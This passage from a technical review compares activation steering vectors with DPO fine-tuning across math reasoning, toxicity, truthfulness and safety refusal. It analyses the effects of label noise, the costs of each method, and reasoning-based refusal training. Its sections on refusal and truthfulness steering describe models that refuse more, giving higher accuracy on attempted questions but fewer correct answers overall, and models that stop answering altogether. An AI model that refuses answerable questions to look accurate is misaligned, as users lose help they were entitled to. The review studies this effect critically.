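| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% |

The vectors did about as well as full training on every model except the plain Llama, where they recovered about 70% of the gain. For the 14-billion-parameter model, training the vectors adjusted 245,000 numbers instead of 14.7 billion, and the optimiser's memory fell from 13.8 gigabytes to 240 kilobytes. But the model has to write new traces throughout training, so this method takes much more computation than subtracting two averages.

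These results are better evidence for steering than the PaLRS comparison, because full training did raise accuracy. But they don't show that the vectors taught the models to reason. Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 0.3%, so much of its gain probably came from learning to finish its answers and put them in a box. Shao and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding answers at random, so a large gain on that model doesn't require learning what makes an answer correct.

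In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained such vectors one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the untrained model and full training. Its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and started each answer with "To", accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. COMPASS lacked this control. The result comes from a different model, but it strengthens the suspicion that steering at the last layer works mostly by changing the first word of the answer.

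A vector at the second-to-last layer produced a larger gain. Besides "To", it favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may keep the model from ending its working too early. Several single-layer vectors matched the full set under greedy decoding, but none did when the models sampled their answers. Part of the full set's benefit is therefore probably just less randomness in the choice of tokens.

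The vectors also transferred between some related models. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

Researchers have also trained steering vectors with a preference loss. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared refusal vectors from different methods, including preference optimisation. The vectors pointed in quite different directions but worked through largely the same parts of the model, so the angle between two vectors is a poor guide to whether they have the same effect.

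### Is DPO itself a kind of steering?

If training a few vectors can match training a whole model, then perhaps training the whole model mostly amounts to adding vectors. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that this is how DPO works. Let $h$ be the model's final-layer activation for prompt $x$, and $e_y$ the stored vector for token $y$. The log-probability of the next token is

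$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\langle h,e_y\rangle-\log\sum_{y'}e^{\langle h,e_{y'}\rangle}.$$

The sum is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels when one compares a chosen token $y_w$ with a rejected token $y_l$:

$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=\langle h,\,v\rangle,\qquad v=e_{y_w}-e_{y_l}.$$

The most direct way to widen this gap is to move $h$ along $v$, regardless of the prompt. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO nudges activations in a shared direction and leaves the model's knowledge mostly unchanged.

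They tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two chat preference datasets. For each new prompt, they measured how far DPO had moved the final-layer activation, then averaged these shifts into one vector. Most of the shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average. Subtracting the average from the trained model's activations almost restored its original behaviour. Pushing the original model's activations along a preference vector improved its ratings and made it less toxic, but stronger pushes eventually made its replies drift away from the request.

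The reversal is good evidence that the shared direction matters for chat, but it is less clear that the rest of the shift doesn't matter. At a cosine of 0.94, the part of a shift perpendicular to the shared direction is still about a third as long as the whole shift. In mathematics, that part could select the right number. Raina and colleagues also compared one activation per prompt, so their test provides little evidence about what DPO changes hundreds of tokens into a solution.

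Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that the derivation gives a fixed direction only for one fixed pair of next tokens. When the pair varies between examples, $v$ varies too, so a shared direction requires a further approximation. For longer responses, the formula holds exactly only at the first token where the two responses differ, because after that each has its own context and activations.

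In reasoning, the right correction varies between problems. If one problem needs "12" instead of "14" and another needs the reverse, the two directions cancel when averaged into a steering vector. DPO can learn both corrections, because changing the parameters can move the activation differently for each prompt. Chat preferences are probably more uniform. If the chosen replies tend to open politely and the rejected ones bluntly, many pairs will push in similar directions.

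Research on toxicity shows in more detail what DPO changes. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that models trained with DPO kept their capacity for toxic text but learned to bypass it. An early explanation was that DPO makes a few toxic neurons less active. A neuron here is a unit that adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the activation, and the toxic ones add vectors associated with offensive words. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* tested this explanation by switching off the most toxic neurons, which accounted for only 31.8% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

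*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), the fuller version of that study, gives even lower figures. Yang, Sondej and colleagues set the 256 most toxic neurons in each of four models to their activity after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 16% in Mistral 7B, and about 3% or less in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. DPO made small changes to neurons throughout the models. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the rest moved towards it, leaving a net reduction.

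These findings rule out a few neurons as the explanation, but a single direction could still explain the effect, because thousands of neurons can each contribute a little to the same direction. Yang and colleagues also subtracted one toxicity direction from the final-layer activations, at a strength chosen to keep the text fluent. One can calculate from their scores what share of DPO's reduction in toxicity this achieved.

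| Model | Toxicity before | After subtracting one direction | After DPO | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 50% |

A single direction therefore achieves at least half of what DPO does here. Yang and colleagues did better by slightly adjusting 55% of the neurons, each according to how its vector lined up with the toxicity direction. This matched or beat DPO on all four models, although the text scored lower on one of their quality measures, overlap with real Wikipedia sentences.

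The toxicity studies and *D-STEER* concern tone or safety, where the same shift in activations suits most prompts. PaLRS and the vectors trained by reinforcement learning concern reasoning, but they don't show what DPO changes inside a model. A direct test would be to train a model with DPO on correct and incorrect traces, measure how its activations shift at many points in new traces, and add the average shift to the original model. If this reproduced most of the gain in accuracy, DPO would amount to steering for reasoning as well.

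### How label errors reach both methods

Steering with a difference in means depends on the same labels as DPO. Let $\mu_c$ be the average activation on correct traces and $\mu_i$ the average on incorrect ones. As in the calculations on bad pairs, $a$ and $b$ are the shares of correct traces among those labelled correct and those labelled incorrect. If the errors are random, so that mislabelled traces are otherwise typical, the difference in means is

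$$\big[a\mu_c+(1-a)\mu_i\big]-\big[b\mu_c+(1-b)\mu_i\big]=(a-b)(\mu_c-\mu_i).$$

Random errors scale the steering vector by $a-b$, which shortens it without changing its direction. The same factor scales DPO's first update. For the model judge in the earlier calculations, $a-b$ is about 0.5 on problems the model solves half the time.

Researchers usually rescale the vector, so the lost length matters little in itself, but the random variation between traces doesn't shrink with it. Suppose that with perfect labels and 100 traces in each group, the random part of the difference is half as long as the true part. The estimated vector then has a cosine of 0.89 with the true direction. If $a-b$ is 0.5, the two parts are equally long and the cosine falls to 0.71. Getting back to 0.89 takes about 400 traces per group, or $1/(a-b)^2$ times as many. Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar increase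 in the data needed for their noise-corrected DPO.

With enough traces, steering should cope with random errors better than DPO does, because a single average can't memorise individual wrong labels.

A checker's systematic errors change the vector's direction. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, and another is 1 for answers in digits and 0 for answers in words. The checker rejects every answer in words and makes no other mistake.

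| Trace | Share of traces | Activation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in digits | 25% | (1, 1) | correct |
| Correct, in words | 25% | (1, 0) | incorrect |
| Incorrect, in digits | 25% | (0, 1) | incorrect |
| Incorrect, in words | 25% | (0, 0) | incorrect |

The true direction is (1, 0). The traces labelled correct average (1, 1) and the others average (1/3, 1/3). The estimated direction is the difference, (2/3, 2/3), which is 45 degrees off. Adding it would push the model equally towards correct answers and answers in digits. If only one answer in ten were in words, the estimate would be about 11 degrees off. More traces wouldn't reduce the error in either case.

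DPO would also learn the preference for digits from these labels. That preference is fairly harmless, but DPO would learn a judge's preference for a confident tone in the same way. When the aim is sound reasoning, traces that reach the right answer by luck also cause systematic errors, because guesses differ from full derivations in length and style as well as validity. One advantage of a steering vector is that researchers can list the tokens it makes more likely, as Sinii and colleagues did, and may notice that it has captured the wrong feature.

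### What each method costs

Making a steering vector takes minutes, but choosing one can take hours because each setting has to be tested. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, a paper on steering models towards truthfulness, give timings for models of about 7 billion parameters. Collecting the activations took 5 minutes on a GPU, however many settings the researchers then tried, while fine-tuning would take 20 minutes for each setting. Generating and scoring answers took about 30 minutes per setting, and would take as long with fine-tuning. At those rates, trying 20 settings takes about 10 hours with steering and 17 with fine-tuning. Steering therefore saves a useful amount of time, but far less than the tenfold difference that La Cava and Tagarelli report, which presumably leaves out their search for the best settings.

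| | DPO on pairs | Difference in means | Vectors trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | usually thousands of pairs | a hundred pairs (PaLRS) to 800 answers of each kind (COMPASS) | problems with a checker, and new traces throughout training |
| Cost | sampling the traces, then training | one pass over the examples, then a search over settings | as much text generation as full training, but little memory for updates |
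| Access | the parameters, during training | the activations, whenever the steered model runs | the model's internals during training, and the activations afterwards |
| Reversibility | return to a saved copy | stop adding the vector, or change its strength | stop adding the vectors |
| Side effects | correct traces can lose probability, and sycophancy can rise | some right answers become wrong, and strong pushes damage other abilities | vectors can harm a related model |

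People who can only send text to a model can't use any of these methods unless the company that runs it offers them as a service. Steering's greatest practical advantage is that users can switch it on for some requests and off for others. DPO produces an ordinary model that needs no special software to run.

The side effects of steering depend heavily on its strength. In the PaLRS experiments, the mathematics vector lowered Llama 3.2 3B's coding score from 60% to 56%, and accuracy generally fell as steering strength increased. The best strength varied between models and tasks, so it would need to be found again for each new combination. DPO also has settings to tune, but its loss scales each pair's update according to how well the model already ranks that pair, whereas a fixed vector is applied at the same strength even to problems the model would have solved without it.

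### Accuracy and willingness to answer

Refusal steering changes whether a model answers, which can make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model attempts 100 questions and gets 60 right. After steering, it refuses half of them, mostly the hard ones, and gets 45 of the other 50 right. Its accuracy on attempted questions rises from 60% to 90%, but it gives 15 fewer right answers. Reports on steering should give the share of questions attempted, the accuracy on those, and the share of all questions answered correctly.

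Truthfulness steering can cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They used one judge to assess whether an answer was true and another to assess whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. They compared their own method, which chooses between several directions based on the current activation, with an older one, inference-time intervention, which adds the same directions for every question. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B.

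| Measure | Unsteered | Same directions every time | Directions chosen by input |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 93.7% | 95.7% | 92.9% |
| Informative | 63.0% | 54.9% | 84.8% |
| True and informative, combined score | 56.7% | 50.9% | 78.5% |
| Refusals | 36.5% | 30.6% | 8.1% |

The older steering method made the model look slightly more truthful but less useful. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift toward refusal, but their counts show that refusals fell while other uninformative answers increased. On Llama 3 8B, the method again raised truthfulness and lowered informativeness, but on Gemma 2 9B it raised the share of informative answers from 73.2% to 90.9%. Steering can therefore make a model more or less likely to give an informative answer, and a truth score alone isn't enough to tell which.

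Choosing a direction for each input improves results, which also suggests that one fixed vector is too crude even for truthfulness. Wang and colleagues think truthful answers form several clusters, such as confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, and that a fixed vector tends to push a chat model towards the kind it produces most easily.

DPO on correctness labels encourages a model to guess rather than admit ignorance, because a rule checker marks a refusal as incorrect, just like a wrong answer. Researchers who want a model to admit ignorance have to label that behaviour separately.

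### Teaching refusal through reasoning

The direction that steering uses for refusal depends partly on how the model learned to refuse. Three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters were trained in different ways on the same mix of 16,000 general and 4,000 safety examples. Imitating plain answers and training on preferences gave fairly similar refusal directions, but imitating answers with written reasoning gave a noticeably different one in all three models.

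Steering those models towards refusal had very different side effects. In a Llama model trained to imitate plain answers, accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 35.5% to 16.5%, and then to zero with stronger steering. Guessing would score about 25% because each question has four options, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped choosing an option, not that it had forgotten the facts. The corresponding Gemma model's accuracy stayed between 53% and 55%.

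In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary refusal hardly involves reasoning. They trained classifiers on the activations of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The classifiers distinguished safe from unsafe answers almost perfectly from the earliest layers, but distinguished true from false answers to reasoning problems only in later layers, with just over 60% accuracy. When the researchers switched off the early-layer attention heads most informative about reasoning, accuracy on the reasoning problems fell to about 50% (chance), while the safety classifiers still worked.

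This fits the wider pattern of steering working better for refusal than for correct reasoning. It is weaker evidence about what the models do, because a classifier may recognise an unsafe answer from its topic alone. The reasoning classifiers' scores also could have fallen by only about 10 points.

Hu and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B to reason about a request before deciding whether to answer. The model gave harmful replies to 26.0% of disguised requests on average after imitating safety examples without reasoning, and to 7.6% after imitating examples with reasoning. Its average score on general tasks was about the same. In roughly 15% of the remaining failures, the reasoning and the reply did not match, with either sound reasoning before a harmful reply or faulty reasoning before a safe one.

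They designed a version of DPO for these cases. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a judge scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the reply and the whole. The less harmful response becomes the chosen one if the gap between the two overall scores is large enough. The loss then treats the reasoning and the reply separately:

$$\mathcal{L}=w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}}+(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reply}},\qquad w=\frac{d_{\text{reasoning}}}{d_{\text{reasoning}}+d_{\text{reply}}},$$

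where each $d$ is the gap in harmfulness between the two responses for that part. If the gap is 1 point for the reasoning and 3 for the reply, the reply gets 75% of the weight. Hu and colleagues report that this made models safer than plain DPO did, with little loss of general ability.

When the chosen response has the better reply but the worse reasoning, the formula gives the reasoning a negative weight. For example, a reasoning gap of −1 and a reply gap of 3 give weights of −0.5 and 1.5. The negative weight correctly pushes the model towards the rejected response's reasoning, but that part of the loss has no minimum, so its updates grow where DPO's would normally shrink. A lower limit of zero on the weights would prevent this.

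The same split could be useful in mathematics, for pairs such as the lucky trace and the slip. One loss could reward the lucky trace for its final answer, while the other rewarded the slip for its reasoning, as scored by a judge. Hu and colleagues tested the method only on safety, where their judge scored harm, and a judge of mathematical reasoning would add its own errors to the labels.
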